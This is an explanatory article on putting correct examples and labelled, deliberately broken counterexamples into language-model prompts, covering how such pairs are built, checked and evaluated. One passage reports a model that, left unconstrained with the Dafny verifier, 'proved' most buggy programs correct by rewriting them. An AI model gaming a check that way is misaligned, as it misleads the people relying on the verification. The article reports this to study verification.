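# Correct examples and deliberately broken counterexamples in prompts for language models

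## What it means to prompt with correct and broken examples

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model to continue. Prompting with correct and broken examples means including some outputs that are right and some that the prompt's author broke on purpose and labelled as wrong. The author hopes the contrast will keep the model from making the same kind of error. Worked examples that come before the real question, right or wrong, are called demonstrations. When they change how the model answers without changing its numerical weights, researchers call this in-context learning.

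The usual vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations followed by a new input, and the model supplies the output. GPT-3 usually got between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in its window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, only an instruction in ordinary language. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on a labelled dataset, typically of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so demonstrations affect the output only while they are in the prompt.

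Researchers have not settled whether a model learns anything from a prompt in the everyday sense. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the demonstrations or recognised tasks from its training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, calls the word "learn" misleading because the demonstrations may only specify which task the user wants.

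The difference between prompting and fine-tuning matters for wrong examples. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on insecure code wrapped in warnings not to use it. These models wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for models trained on the same kind of code without warnings and a baseline of 16.7%. The warnings gave almost no protection, and the models reproduced the warning format in every output. Because this result comes from fine-tuning, it does not settle how a labelled wrong answer in a prompt affects a model, but it does make it unsafe to assume that the label will stop the model from imitating the answer.

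### A mixed prompt and its notation

A mixed prompt contains both correct examples and counterexamples, which are outputs that break a stated rule and are labeled as doing so. The invented prompt below asks for appointment reminders, with the rule that each one gives the day, the time and the room. The failure type, meaning the kind of error the prompt's writer wants to prevent, is leaving out any of these.

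```
Turn each record into a one-sentence reminder.
The reminder must give the day, the time and the room.

A prompt for writing appointment reminders might include the record "dentist appointment; Tuesday; 14:30; room 4" with a wrong reminder and a correct one. The wrong reminder is "Your dentist appointment is on Tuesday at 14:30", and the prompt explains that the room is missing. The correct reminder is "Your dentist appointment is on Tuesday at 14:30 in room 4."

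Record: eye test; Friday; 09:15; room 11
Wrong reminder: Your eye test is on Friday in room 11.
Why it is wrong: The time is missing.
Correct reminder: Your eye test is on Friday at 09:15 in room 11.

Record: blood test; Monday; 08:00; room 2
Correct reminder:
```

The model continues from the last line. Each wrong reminder differs from its correct version by a single deletion. A short program could check whether the output follows the rule by searching it for the three values. Deleting the lines that begin "Wrong reminder" and "Why it is wrong" would leave a prompt with only correct examples.

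Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, write such demonstrations in a compact notation. Let *q* be a question, *a* a correct answer, *w* a wrong answer, and *r* an explanation of the error. The three forms are then:

- (*q*, *a*): the ordinary demonstration
- (*q*, *w*, *a*): a wrong answer beside the correct one
- (*q*, *w*, *r*, *a*): the same, with the error explained

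The reminder prompt uses the last form. Alazraki and colleagues worked with arithmetic, where both *w* and *a* include the steps of the calculation. One of their questions is about the calories in a box with 4 bags of 20 cookies, at 20 calories a cookie. The wrong answer starts with the correct figure of 400 calories per bag, then divides it by 4 to get 100 for the box. The correct answer multiplies 80 cookies by 20 calories to get 1,600. The version with *r* includes a few sentences explaining that the calories per bag should have been multiplied by the number of bags.

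A prompt can include a wrong answer without a correct answer to the same input. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) uses a format whose negative examples consist of an input, an unacceptable output, a reason, and a suggestion for fixing the output. The format lists these separately from the positive examples, which need not use the same inputs. When a prompt pairs a wrong answer with a correct one, the difference between them shows where the error is, even without an explanation. If there is no correct answer to compare, the explanation has to show this.

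Brown and colleagues used correct demonstrations when they brought few-shot prompting to wide attention in 2020. A year later Mishra and colleagues gave GPT-3 instructions, including negative examples, that researchers had originally written for paid human annotators. The model scored 24 with the negative examples and 44 without them, on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added a chain of thought to each demonstration, with the intermediate steps written out before the final answer. With eight such demonstrations, Google's PaLM model set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Once demonstrations contained reasoning, prompt writers could break the reasoning as well as the answer. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Chia, Chen and colleagues,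 2023) paired valid and invalid reasoning for the same question.

### Three things called a "negative example"

Papers on prompting use "negative example", "negative sample" and "hard negative" for at least three things. Suppose the task is to decide whether a piece of code implements bubble sort, a simple sorting algorithm.

| What the prompt contains | Code shown | Answer shown | Is that answer right? |
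|---|---|---|---|
| A counterexample | A bubble sort | "No", labelled as wrong | No |
| A member of the negative class | A selection sort, which is a different algorithm | "No" | Yes |
| A hard case | An unusual bubble sort that the model had misclassified | "Yes" | Yes |

Only the counterexample shows the model a mistake. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1,616 language tasks, calls such a counterexample a "negative example". Each negative example consists of an input, an incorrect or invalid output, and a short explanation.

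The negative class is the set of inputs whose right answer is "no". *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (Neumüller, Boll et al., 2026) asked three models to rate, on a scale from 0 to 4, whether Java methods implemented one of seven algorithms. Its negative examples were working code that did not implement the algorithm. In a pilot study, near misses, such as selection sort when the target was bubble sort, generally worked better than unrelated code. To make sure the answer beside each demonstration was right, three researchers scored every one independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Demonstrations like these show where a category ends without containing anything broken.

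A hard case is an input that the model tends to get wrong, shown with its right answer. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *The Value of Being Wrong*, built a store of these for models that answer questions about images. They ran each model three times over a labelled collection and kept the images on which its majority answer was wrong. For example, the model might have answered "brick" for a concrete building. If its first answer to a new image is close in meaning to "brick", the concrete building can go into the prompt as an example, under a heading with the word "tricky". The prompt shows the right answer, "concrete", but not "brick", which is used only to search the store. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) also uses wrong answers to search, but for additional correct demonstrations.

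A result for one of these kinds of example may not hold for another. In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) compared two kinds of prompt on 17 text classification datasets, using four models of six to eight billion parameters. One kind showed each input with the model's earlier prediction followed by the true label, and the other showed only the true label. They varied how many of the eight demonstrations used inputs the model had misclassified, from none to all. Performance with the first kind of prompt fell as the share of misclassified inputs rose, and once the share reached 25% it was significantly worse than with ordinary prompts. With true labels alone, the share made no significant difference, so the harm came from showing the wrong labels rather than from using hard inputs.

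That comparison is imperfect because the first kind of prompt also changed the task by asking the model to revise a label it had already given, and the wrong labels were the model's own errors rather than deliberate ones. The effect of hard cases also varies. On OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge, Zhao and Yu raised one model's score from 43.2% to 47.8% by adding hard cases matched to its likely error, while hard cases picked at random left it at 42.9%. The claim that negative examples help is therefore close to meaningless without knowing which kind of example the prompts contained.

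### Accuracy and the targeted failure rate

A counterexample has a specific purpose, so a test of it needs a specific measure as well as a general one. For *N* outputs:

- accuracy = (number of correct outputs) / *N*
- targeted failure rate = (number of outputs showing the failure type that the counterexamples were chosen to prevent) / *N*

The two can differ. The invented figures below describe 100 reminders written under a positive-only prompt and under two mixed prompts, A and B. No reminder has more than one error.

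| | Positive-only | Mixed prompt A | Mixed prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Required item missing (the target) | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Other errors | 20 | 10 | 28 |

Prompt A raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, but only by reducing other errors, such as a miscopied time or a second sentence. The rate of omissions, which the counterexamples were meant to reduce, stays at 10%. Prompt B removes four fifths of the omissions, but accuracy doesn't change because other errors take their place. Readers of a study that reported only accuracy would conclude that A succeeded and B failed.

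Measuring omissions as a share of errors can also mislead. Omissions are 10 of 30 errors under the positive-only prompt and 10 of 20 under prompt A, so their share rises from a third to half even though a user would see just as many of them. Dividing by all outputs avoids this.

Scores based on text overlap make a named failure even harder to see. Mishra and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both report ROUGE-L, which rewards an output for sharing words with a reference answer in the same order. The dentist reminder that lacks its room number is wrong by the rule in the prompt, but it scores about 84 out of 100 because all eight of its words appear, in order, among the eleven words of the correct version.

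### What to compare a mixed prompt with

The reminder prompt can be cut down in several ways, and each gives a different baseline. Keeping only the first line and the final record gives a prompt with no examples and no stated rule. If the full mixed prompt beats it, the cause could be the counterexamples, but it could as easily be the correct reminders, which show the wording and layout, or the rule in the second line. Neumüller and colleagues report results that illustrate this problem, with members of the negative class in place of counterexamples. Their Llama model had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.70 with no demonstrations and 0.77 with two positive and two negative ones. Two positive demonstrations alone also gave 0.77, so adding the negative ones did not raise the score.

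The positive-only prompt is therefore the more informative baseline, provided it is about as long as the mixed one. Wrong answers add text, and longer prompts may help or hurt for reasons unrelated to the errors in them. GPT-3's fall from 44 to 24 could be due to the negative examples themselves or to the added length, since the instructions that included them were also longer. To control for length, Alazraki and colleagues extended their positive-only prompt from eight demonstrations to fourteen, which roughly matched the length of eight demonstrations with wrong answers. But the longer prompt then contained six questions that the mixed prompt lacked. Matching both length and questions in one prompt is difficult, so a careful test uses two positive-only prompts, one with the same questions as the mixed prompt and one with the same length.

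Another baseline keeps both opening lines of the reminder prompt and drops every demonstration, leaving only the written instruction. This remedy takes the least effort and is probably the one most people would try first. If stating that the reminder must give the room prevents omissions as well as the counterexamples do, there is no reason to write the counterexamples.

The effect of explaining the error in a broken example needs to be measured separately from the effect of the example itself. Wang and colleagues trained versions of a three-billion-parameter model on different prompt formats and tested each version on its own format. A task definition with two positive examples scored 54.3. Adding two negative examples did not change the score, and adding explanations as well lowered it to 52.6. Comparing only the shortest and longest of these formats would have shown a small loss, with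 no way to trace it to the explanations. Because each version was trained on its format, these scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle such a prompt without that training.

These baselines also have to be decent prompts. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of methods in which a model revises its own answers, found that many studies had used weak prompts for the first answers, in some cases with wrong labels in the demonstrations, which made the revisions look more effective than they were. A careless positive-only prompt would make a mixed prompt look better than it is in the same way.

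## How correct examples and counterexamples are built and checked

Each pair in a mixed prompt has one output labeled right and one labeled wrong. Either label can be mistaken, because an output that looks broken may be acceptable and one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. Building a pair mostly means stating the rules precisely and checking both outputs against them.

Finding the items that two lists have in common is a small task that illustrates the procedure. For [1,4,5] and [4,5,9], the correct output is [4,5]. This is an illustration rather than an experiment, but anyone can check it by eye, so mistakes in the procedure are easy to see.

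### From a failure type to a finished prompt

The author first names a type of failure that is specific enough to produce on purpose and count afterwards, such as "leaves out a common item." "Gets the list wrong" is too vague to show the author what to break.

Next, the author writes the rules that a correct output must meet. The list task has three:

1. Every item in the output is in both input lists.
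2. No common item is missing from the output.
3. No item appears more than once in the output.

Leaving out a common item breaks rule 2. The author also needs the other two rules to tell whether a broken output has one fault or several.

The author then produces a correct output, [4,5], and mutates it, which means making a small, deliberate change that should break a rule. Deleting the 5 gives [4]. Both outputs now go through a checker, which is whatever decides if an output meets the rules. It can be a program, a proof tool, a language model or a person. Here a short Python function is enough:

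```python
def check(a, b, output):
    rule_1 = all(x in a and x in b for x in output)
    rule_2 = all(x in output for x in a if x in b)
    rule_3 = len(output) == len(set(output))
    return rule_1, rule_2, rule_3
```

The function tests each rule separately, so its result shows which rule an output breaks as well as whether it breaks one. These are the results for [4,5] and five mutants:

| Output | Change to [4,5] | Rule 1: only common items | Rule 2: nothing missing | Rule 3: no duplicates |
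|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4,5] | None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| [4] | Delete 5 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| [4,5,9] | Add 9 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| [4,4,5] | Repeat 4 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| [5,4] | Swap the items | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| [4,9] | Replace 5 with 9 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A prompt meant to prevent omissions needs only [4]. The author labels it, adds an explanation if the prompt is to have one, and places it beside the correct output:

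```
Return the items that appear in both lists.
Every item in the output must be in both lists. No common item
may be missing. No item may appear twice.
```

Lists: [1,4,5] and [4,5,9]
Wrong output: [4]
Why it is wrong: 5 is in both lists but is missing from the output.
Correct output: [4,5]

Lists: [2,6,7,8] and [3,6,8]
Correct output:
```

The labels apply only to the outputs, since the input lists contain no errors. Like the reminder prompt, this one ends with the label for a correct output.

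### What makes a pair valid

Let *x* be the input, *c* the correct example's output and *w* the counterexample's output. Let *k* be the rule that the author means to break. The pair is valid if it meets four conditions:

- *c* passes every rule for *x*.
- *w* fails rule *k*.
- *w* passes every rule other than *k*.
- *w* differs little from *c*.

The third condition excludes [4,9]. Replacing one item produces it, but it leaves out 5 and includes an item from only one list. The label "wrong" does not show which of these is the problem. An explanation could name both, but the pair would no longer isolate a single type of failure.

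"Differs little" has no fixed threshold. The empty list and [4] both break only rule 2, but the empty list removes the whole answer, while [4] is missing only the 5. Someone who saw the empty list labelled as wrong could conclude that the output must never be empty, which is false for lists with nothing in common.

Swapping the items gives [5,4], which fails the second condition because it breaks no rule. In mutation testing, engineers make small changes to a program to see whether its tests detect them, and they call a harmless change like this one an equivalent mutant. Labelling [5,4] as wrong would add a rule about order that the author never wrote down. If the user wants the items in ascending order, the author can add that as rule 4, which makes [5,4] a valid counterexample.

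This is also why the checker should test the rules instead of comparing the output with a stored answer. A program that accepted only an exact match with [4,5] would reject [5,4], and the author would mistake that acceptable output for a broken one.

Sometimes no output can meet all four conditions, because the rules overlap. For example, if the author adds a rule that the output must have as many items as the lists have in common, deleting 5 breaks both that rule and rule 2. The new rule follows from the first three, so the author can drop it. When two rules overlap and neither is redundant, the explanation beside the counterexample has to distinguish between them.

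### Mutations written by a program

For outputs with a regular structure, a program can do the mutating. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, used a 400-line Python script to mutate the expected outputs of programming exercises. It made up to five mutants for each test, and the type of the output determined the change:

- For a true-or-false value, the script flipped it.
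- For a whole number, it added or subtracted a random value from 1 to 10.
- For text, it replaced one character or added one at the end.
- For a list of whole numbers, it deleted an item or inserted a random value at a random position.

One exercise, almost the same as the list task, asks for the shared elements of [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10]. The expected output is [4,5], but Lahiri notes that [5,4] would also be acceptable. The script never produces this equivalent mutant, because a single deletion or insertion cannot turn [4,5] into [5,4]. This is luck, since Lahiri's formal definition of a mutant covers any output that differs from the expected one. A script that could also swap items would have treated [5,4] as wrong.

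With random changes, the author can't choose which rule is broken. Inserting a 4 into [4,5] breaks rule 3, while inserting a 9 breaks rule 1. For a prompt, writing one operation per rule is simpler: deleting an item breaks rule 2, adding an item from only one of the input lists breaks rule 1, and repeating an item breaks rule 3. The author still has to run the checker afterwards, because an operation can fail to break its rule. If the two lists have nothing in common, for instance, there is no item to delete, so the first operation returns the correct output unchanged.

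Prose is harder to mutate this way. Deleting "in room 4" from an appointment reminder leaves a grammatical sentence, but deleting only "4" leaves "in room", so the counterexample has an unintended grammatical error as well as the missing room number.

### Mutations written by a language model

A language model can write counterexamples that are fluent but wrong. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write a wrong answer to each of 11,265 instructions. They used the answers to fine-tune small models on bad data rather than as demonstrations in prompts, but their instructions to Gemini could also be used to write such demonstrations.

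The central instruction to Gemini was "Obey the General, Violate the Specific". Gemini had to perform the requested type of task, such as writing a poem or a list, but get the specific content wrong. If the request is for a haiku about winter, the example answer is a haiku about summer. If the request is for the three largest countries, the example answer is Vatican City, Monaco and San Marino. The wrong answer also had to keep the requested format, stay within 20% of the correct answer's length, sound confident and contain no explanation. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored each wrong answer from 0 to 5, and Scaria and colleagues regenerated those that scored below 4.

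This score favours obviously wrong answers, which conflicts with the condition that a counterexample should differ little from the correct output. A worked example in the scoring prompt asks for double the number 5. The answer 11 scores 1 as a "tiny tweak", and 2.5 scores 4 because halving is the opposite of doubling. By the written scale, [4] would probably score 3, as an answer in the right format that differs only slightly from the correct one, so Gemini would have had to write another. The method would suit counterexamples better if it kept its requirements on format and length but rewarded small differences.

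The scoring prompt is also inconsistent. Its scale gives a 1 to an answer that copies the correct one, but its worked example of a copied answer gets a 0. The scale allows a 3 for an answer in the right format with a slight difference. Both 7 and 11 fit that description, but the examples give 7 a 3 and 11 a 1. A scoring prompt with demonstrations is a few-shot prompt, so its examples need the same checks as the examples it is used to score.

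#### Keeping the correct part fixed

When the output is a chain of reasoning, the author may want several versions of one error. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, describe a way to produce them. Their main method, TARE, searches for prompts that keep working when someone rephrases them. In an extension to reasoning, they split a wrong solution into the correct steps before the error and the error itself. A model then rewrites only the error:

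$$\{\, s_{\text{correct}} \oplus G^{(i)}(s_{\text{flaw}}) \,\}_{i=1}^{K}$$

Here *s*<sub>correct</sub> is the correct part, *s*<sub>flaw</sub> is the error, *G*<sup>(*i*)</sup> is the *i*th rewrite of the error, and ⊕ joins two pieces of text. This gives *K* solutions that start the same way and go wrong for the same reason. Wan and colleagues look for the version that performs worst and use feedback on it to repair the original solution, so they are not building counterexamples either.

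In the list task, the correct part might be "4 is in both lists." If the error is stopping too early, two possible rewrites are "That is a common item, so the answer is [4]" and "There is no need to look at the other items, so the answer is [4]." "5 is only in the first list, so the answer is [4]" gives the same output but misreads the second list, which is a different error, so it does not belong in the set. All three sentences break rule 2. Whether the difference between the errors matters depends on how narrowly the author has defined the failure type.

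TARE's main method also shows what equivalent mutants look like in prose. To test a prompt for counting objects, a model replaces "helpful" with "supportive" and "count" with "tally" while keeping the task and the output format. The changes are meant to preserve the meaning. A model told to break a sentence can easily make the same kind of change by accident, which would leave a paraphrase labeled "wrong".

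#### How often a corruption fails

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough idea of how often a deliberate mistake failed to change the answer with the models of the time. To test whether a model's answers depended on the reasoning it wrote out, the researchers had an Anthropic model of the Claude 1.3 generation add a mistake to one step and then rewrite the remaining steps to follow from it. They read the results and found that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly lead to a different answer, so up to a third may have left the answer intact.

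This was an informal judgement about a model that is now several generations old, so it is not an estimate for current models. The reason for the failures is still relevant, because a false step need not affect the result. In the list task, a model could write that the first list has four items and still arrive at [4,5]. That sample would break a rule about the reasoning but none about the output. An author who breaks reasoning therefore needs separate rules for the steps and the answer, and has to check both. The same applies to broken reasoning from other sources, such as shuffled steps, wrong answers from weaker models or a model's own past mistakes.

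#### Changing the question instead of the output

Mutation can also start from the question. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) presents Forge, a system that improves prompts automatically. Forge runs a program made of prompted model calls, groups the failures by cause and revises the prompt. When the score stops improving, a model writes new training questions based on each cause of failure.

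In one case the program had to name the actor who played Marty McFly in the *Back to the Future* films and co-hosted a particular Emmy ceremony. It answered "Michael J. Fox", but the benchmark's answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge recorded the failure as a name in the wrong form and generated four kinds of question from it. The last column of the table applies the same idea to leaving out a common item.

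| Kind | Purpose | Yuan and Qian's example | A version for the list task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Test the correction on new material | Full name of the actor who played Agent J in *Men in Black*: Willard Carroll Smith II | New lists with several common items, all of which the answer must include |
| Negative | Show where the correction does not apply | Professional name of the actress born Caryn Elaine Johnson: Whoopi Goldberg | New lists, with a request for any one common item |
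| Boundary | Change the one condition that decides the answer | The Marty McFly question again, but asking for his professional name: Michael J. Fox | The same lists, with a request for the smallest common item: [4] |
| Stress | Add distractions | Full name of the musician who wrote "Manic Monday", with articles about other people called Prince: Prince Rogers Nelson | Long lists with similar numbers, such as 45 and 54 |

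Each of these examples pairs a question with its right answer, so none is a counterexample. The negative kind is closer to a member of the negative class. The boundary kind is still useful for writing counterexamples because it shows that a label of "wrong" depends on the exact question. The answer [4] is wrong for one question about the two lists and right for another.

The original failure is a little like [5,4]. "Michael J. Fox" names the right person, and the question, as Yuan and Qian report it, asks which actor it was without requesting a full name. The program broke a rule that existed only in the benchmark's answers. A prompt author who labelled "Michael J. Fox" as wrong without stating that rule would be teaching a requirement that isn't in the instructions.

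Forge raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 55.66 with the original prompts to 72.18. Yuan and Qian added its parts one at a time:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 55.66 |
| With automatic prompt search | 64.17 |
| With new questions based on random training items | 62.38 |
| With new questions based on grouped failures | 68.24 |
| With the four kinds of mutation | 72.18 |

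New questions helped only when they targeted known failures. Together, the four kinds of question added 3.94 points to a system that already had the other parts, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the negative kind. None of the questions came with a labelled wrong answer, so the gain is not evidence that counterexamples help.

Forge checks each new question with a second model, which has access to the same tools as the first. This model judges whether the question is valid (well formed, with the right answer) and faithful (testing the intended failure in the intended way). On four benchmarks where Yuan and Qian counted every attempt, the system kept 234 of 270, and the share ranged from 73% to 98% across benchmarks. Another 11 attempts produced unusable text. The second model rejected the remaining 25, nine as invalid, seven as unfaithful and nine as both.

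The seven unfaithful questions were correct but tested the wrong thing, so a check for correctness alone would not have caught them. A counterexample can have a similar flaw if it breaks a rule other than the intended one. These counts include only the questions the second model rejected, so they don't show how many flawed questions it accepted.

### Checking with tests and proof tools

The list checker works because its three rules are complete. If the author forgot one, the checker would accept some wrong outputs. Software researchers have the same problem with specifications, which are machine-checkable rules about a program's behaviour. They test a specification on outputs or programs that they know are wrong, and if it accepts one, a rule is missing. The same test can be used on a checker for prompt examples, but the studies that use it do not build prompts, so they provide no evidence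 about whether counterexamples help a model.

Lahiri's 2024 study contains an example that fits the list task closely. GPT-4 had written a specification for the shared-elements exercise, and the human reviewers had given it their highest label, "strong". It required every returned item to be in both lists and prohibited duplicates. Those are rules 1 and 3. Nothing corresponded to rule 2, so the specification accepted both [4] and [5] where the right output was [4,5]. Lahiri measures this gap with a completeness score:

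completeness = (number of mutated outputs that the specification rejects) / (number of mutated outputs)

The score here was 0.6. Changing one symbol, to turn "if an item is in the output, it is in both lists" into "if and only if", would have supplied the missing rule. An author who used the weak specification as a checker would see [4] pass every rule and discard it as an equivalent mutant, even though it is the failure the prompt should prevent.

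#### Choosing wrong outputs that expose a gap

Some wrong outputs are better than others at exposing rules missing from a specification. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed their wrong outputs to represent mistakes that a weak specification might miss. A language model proposed inputs for a program, and the researchers ran the program to get the true outputs. A model then proposed plausible wrong outputs. For a program that finds the largest number in [3,1,4,1,5], the true output is 5. The wrong outputs were 14, the sum of the list; 100, which is larger than everything in it; and 3, which is in the list but is not the largest. A fourth test used an empty list, for which the program returns −1, and gave 99 as the wrong output.

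One specification covered only non-empty lists and required only that the output be at least as large as every item. It rejected one of the four outputs, the 3. With an added rule that the output must come from the list, it rejected three. The empty-list case was still accepted because neither version had a rule for it. Huang and colleagues used the share of rejected outputs as a reward for training models to write specifications. With this reward, a model with seven billion parameters improved its completeness by 26.46% relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

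Running a trusted program is a reliable way to get correct outputs, but other outputs may also be correct. Huang and colleagues count an output as wrong if the program cannot produce it. A program for the list task that always keeps the order of the first list would never return [5,4], so [5,4] would count as wrong even though the user would accept it. A prompt writer therefore has to check each counterexample against the task's rules as well as the program.

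A perfect rejection rate may mean that the rules are complete, or only that none of the wrong outputs tested exposes a gap in them. Huang and colleagues therefore have a model look for gaps that the tests might have missed, and generate more tests if it finds any.

#### Testing the checker in both directions

A checker can also be too strict, so it needs outputs that it should accept as well as ones that it should reject. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses both to test specifications for 500 real software bugs. The corrected code must satisfy the bug's specification, and the code from before the fix must fail it. The researchers also change the corrected code one operator at a time and require a high share of these mutants to fail. Language models then audit the specification by writing more correct and buggy versions, each labelled with the verdict it should get. If any verdict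 differs from its label, the specification goes back for revision.

A similar test of the list checker takes a minute. It should accept [4,5] and [5,4] and reject [4], [4,5,9] and [4,4,5]. If it accepts [4], rule 2 is missing or faulty. If it rejects [5,4], the checker contains an unintended rule about order.

The bugs in this collection would also work well in a prompt, with the code before a fix as the counterexample and the code after it as the correct example. Real programmers made these bugs, and a fix changes 14 lines on average, so the two versions often differ little. The other changes in each fix would need checking, since a patch may correct several things at once.

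Ma and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications for these bugs, and only 56% passed their audit. The others usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour, as rules 1 and 3 would without rule 2. A model that drafts the rules for a prompt can make the same mistake, so its rules need testing before anyone uses them to label examples.

#### Tests and proofs for code

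An author can show that a program is broken by finding one permitted input on which it gives a wrong result. Showing that it is correct requires knowing that it works for every permitted input, and tests cover only some of them. Ma and colleagues found that about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still faulty, so an author who relied on those tests could have put a faulty patch into a prompt as a correct example.

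Proof tools can cover all permitted inputs. The programming language Dafny has a built-in verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. If the verifier finds no proof, the program may still be correct. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, therefore asks for a proof that the program violates its specification. One faulty program in the paper should add 1 to every number in a list and return the average, but it adds 1 only once, to the total. For the list [0,0] it returns 1/2 instead of 1. Dafny can prove that the program violates its specification on this input, which is much stronger evidence of a fault than a failed attempt to prove the program correct. The same distinction applies to parts of a proof, such as loop invariants, which are conditions that must hold on every pass through a loop.

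Lahiri tried the method on 103 correct programs and 103 buggy ones, using a language model to translate each from Python into Dafny. The method gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs and was right about 92% of those. The 78 programs without a verdict would be a minor problem for someone writing a prompt, who needs only a handful of pairs and can discard any that the tool cannot settle.

One of the method's apparent errors was an error in the data. The task was to sort an array of non-negative whole numbers, and the dataset labelled one version of the program as buggy because it failed an extra test that included a negative number. The program was correct for every input the task allowed, so it was an equivalent mutant with the wrong label. The mistake would have been hard to find by rerunning the tests, since the extra test had caused it. An author can avoid this by writing down which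 inputs are allowed along with the rules, and judging outputs only on those inputs.

The remaining errors came from the checking process. In one case, a program that should return the largest item in a list returned that item plus 1. The language model had to define "largest item" for the proof tool and copied the definition from the buggy program, including the extra 1. The tool then proved that the program met the faulty definition. Whoever writes the definitions should therefore do so without looking at the broken output.

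The rules should also stay fixed during checking. When Lahiri let a model work with Dafny without that restriction, the model produced proofs for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In most of the false proofs, it had rewritten the program.

Even correct labels would not guarantee good pairs in this dataset. Its buggy programs are separately written solutions rather than small edits of the correct ones, and the median difference in length is two lines. They can differ from the correct program in structure, variable names and method as well as in the bug, so they often lack the close similarity that a counterexample should have to the correct example.

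### Failure types that no program can test

Many rules can't be checked by a program. A program can test whether a reminder includes the room number, but not whether a summary misleads its readers or a reply to a complaint sounds dismissive. Sometimes the author can replace part of a rule with something a program can test. For example, "the summary must not mislead" might become "every figure in the summary must appear in the source". But a summary can mislead even when its figures are accurate, so a model or a person still has to judge whether it does.

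Lahiri's 2026 study gives some idea of how reliable a model is in this role. A language model saw each of the 206 programs with its specification and had to decide whether the program met it. It rejected 56 of the 103 correct programs and accepted only 2 of the 103 buggy ones. The two kinds of verdict therefore deserve different amounts of trust:

| Model's verdict | Programs | Verdict was mistaken |
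|---|---|---|
| Meets the specification | 49 | 2 (4%) |
| Breaks the specification | 157 | 56 (36%) |

Such a judge would be good at screening correct examples. It would discard more than half of the usable ones, but few bad ones would get through. It would be much worse at confirming counterexamples, because it often marks correct outputs as wrong, which would let equivalent mutants into a prompt.

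The damage depends on how many mutants are equivalent. Suppose that 10 out of 100 are, and that the judge makes errors at the same rates as in Lahiri's study. It would reject about 88 of the 90 broken outputs and about 5 of the 10 equivalent ones. Around 6% of the confirmed counterexamples would then be correct outputs, compared with 10% if nobody had checked. A prompt with four of these counterexamples would have roughly a one in five chance of containing at least one false label. Other models and tasks will have different error rates, and the judge in this study had a precise specification to work from, which is missing for a task like deciding whether a reply sounds dismissive.

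People also make mistakes. Lahiri's 2024 study found at least two other specifications that reviewers had labelled as strong even though they accepted wrong outputs. One, for a program that finds the greatest difference between any two numbers in a list, accepted any result at least that large. The people who prepared the exercises had also miscopied some of the tests. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a prompt that used it as a correct example would have shown the model a wrong answer.

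Independent judgements, like those Neumüller and colleagues collected for their demonstrations, can catch some of these errors. It also helps to ask the judge, whether a model or a person, to point to the words that break the rule as well as give a verdict. The judge would then name the missing 5 for [4] and find nothing to name for [5,4]. These checks can't establish that the rules express what the user wants. Ma and colleagues say this can't be guaranteed when the user's intention exists only in ordinary language, even with proof tools for everything else.

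For a prompt with four fixed pairs, two people can read every pair carefully in a few minutes, which is probably the best check available. This becomes impractical when a program selects different counterexamples for each new question from a store of thousands. An automatic judge then checks the pairs instead, and its error rate becomes the error rate of the labels.

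## Theory and measurements inside models: why a contrast could help or harm

Correct examples can fit several rules at once. If the output for the lists [1,4,5] and [4,5,9] is [4,5], the rule could be to return every common item or to return one or more common items. Showing the output [4], labelled as wrong, rules out the second rule. But the counterexample could also do harm, because language models tend to continue the patterns in a prompt, and [4] is part of the pattern even when it is labelled as wrong.

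### Winston's near misses

The idea that a learner needs almost-right examples is much older than language models. Winston (1970), in *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, described a program that learned concepts from scenes made of toy blocks. In a later lecture, Winston explained the method with an arch, which here means two upright blocks with a third lying across them:

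1. The program stores the arch as a network of relations, such as which block supports which. It cannot yet tell which relations matter.
2. The teacher shows the same blocks with the top one no longer resting on the uprights, and labels the scene "not an arch". The missing support is the only difference, so the program changes "supports" to "must support".
3. The teacher pushes the uprights together under the top block and again labels the scene "not an arch". The program adds "must not touch".
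4. The teacher shows an arch with a red top instead of a white one. This is still an arch, so the program allows either colour.

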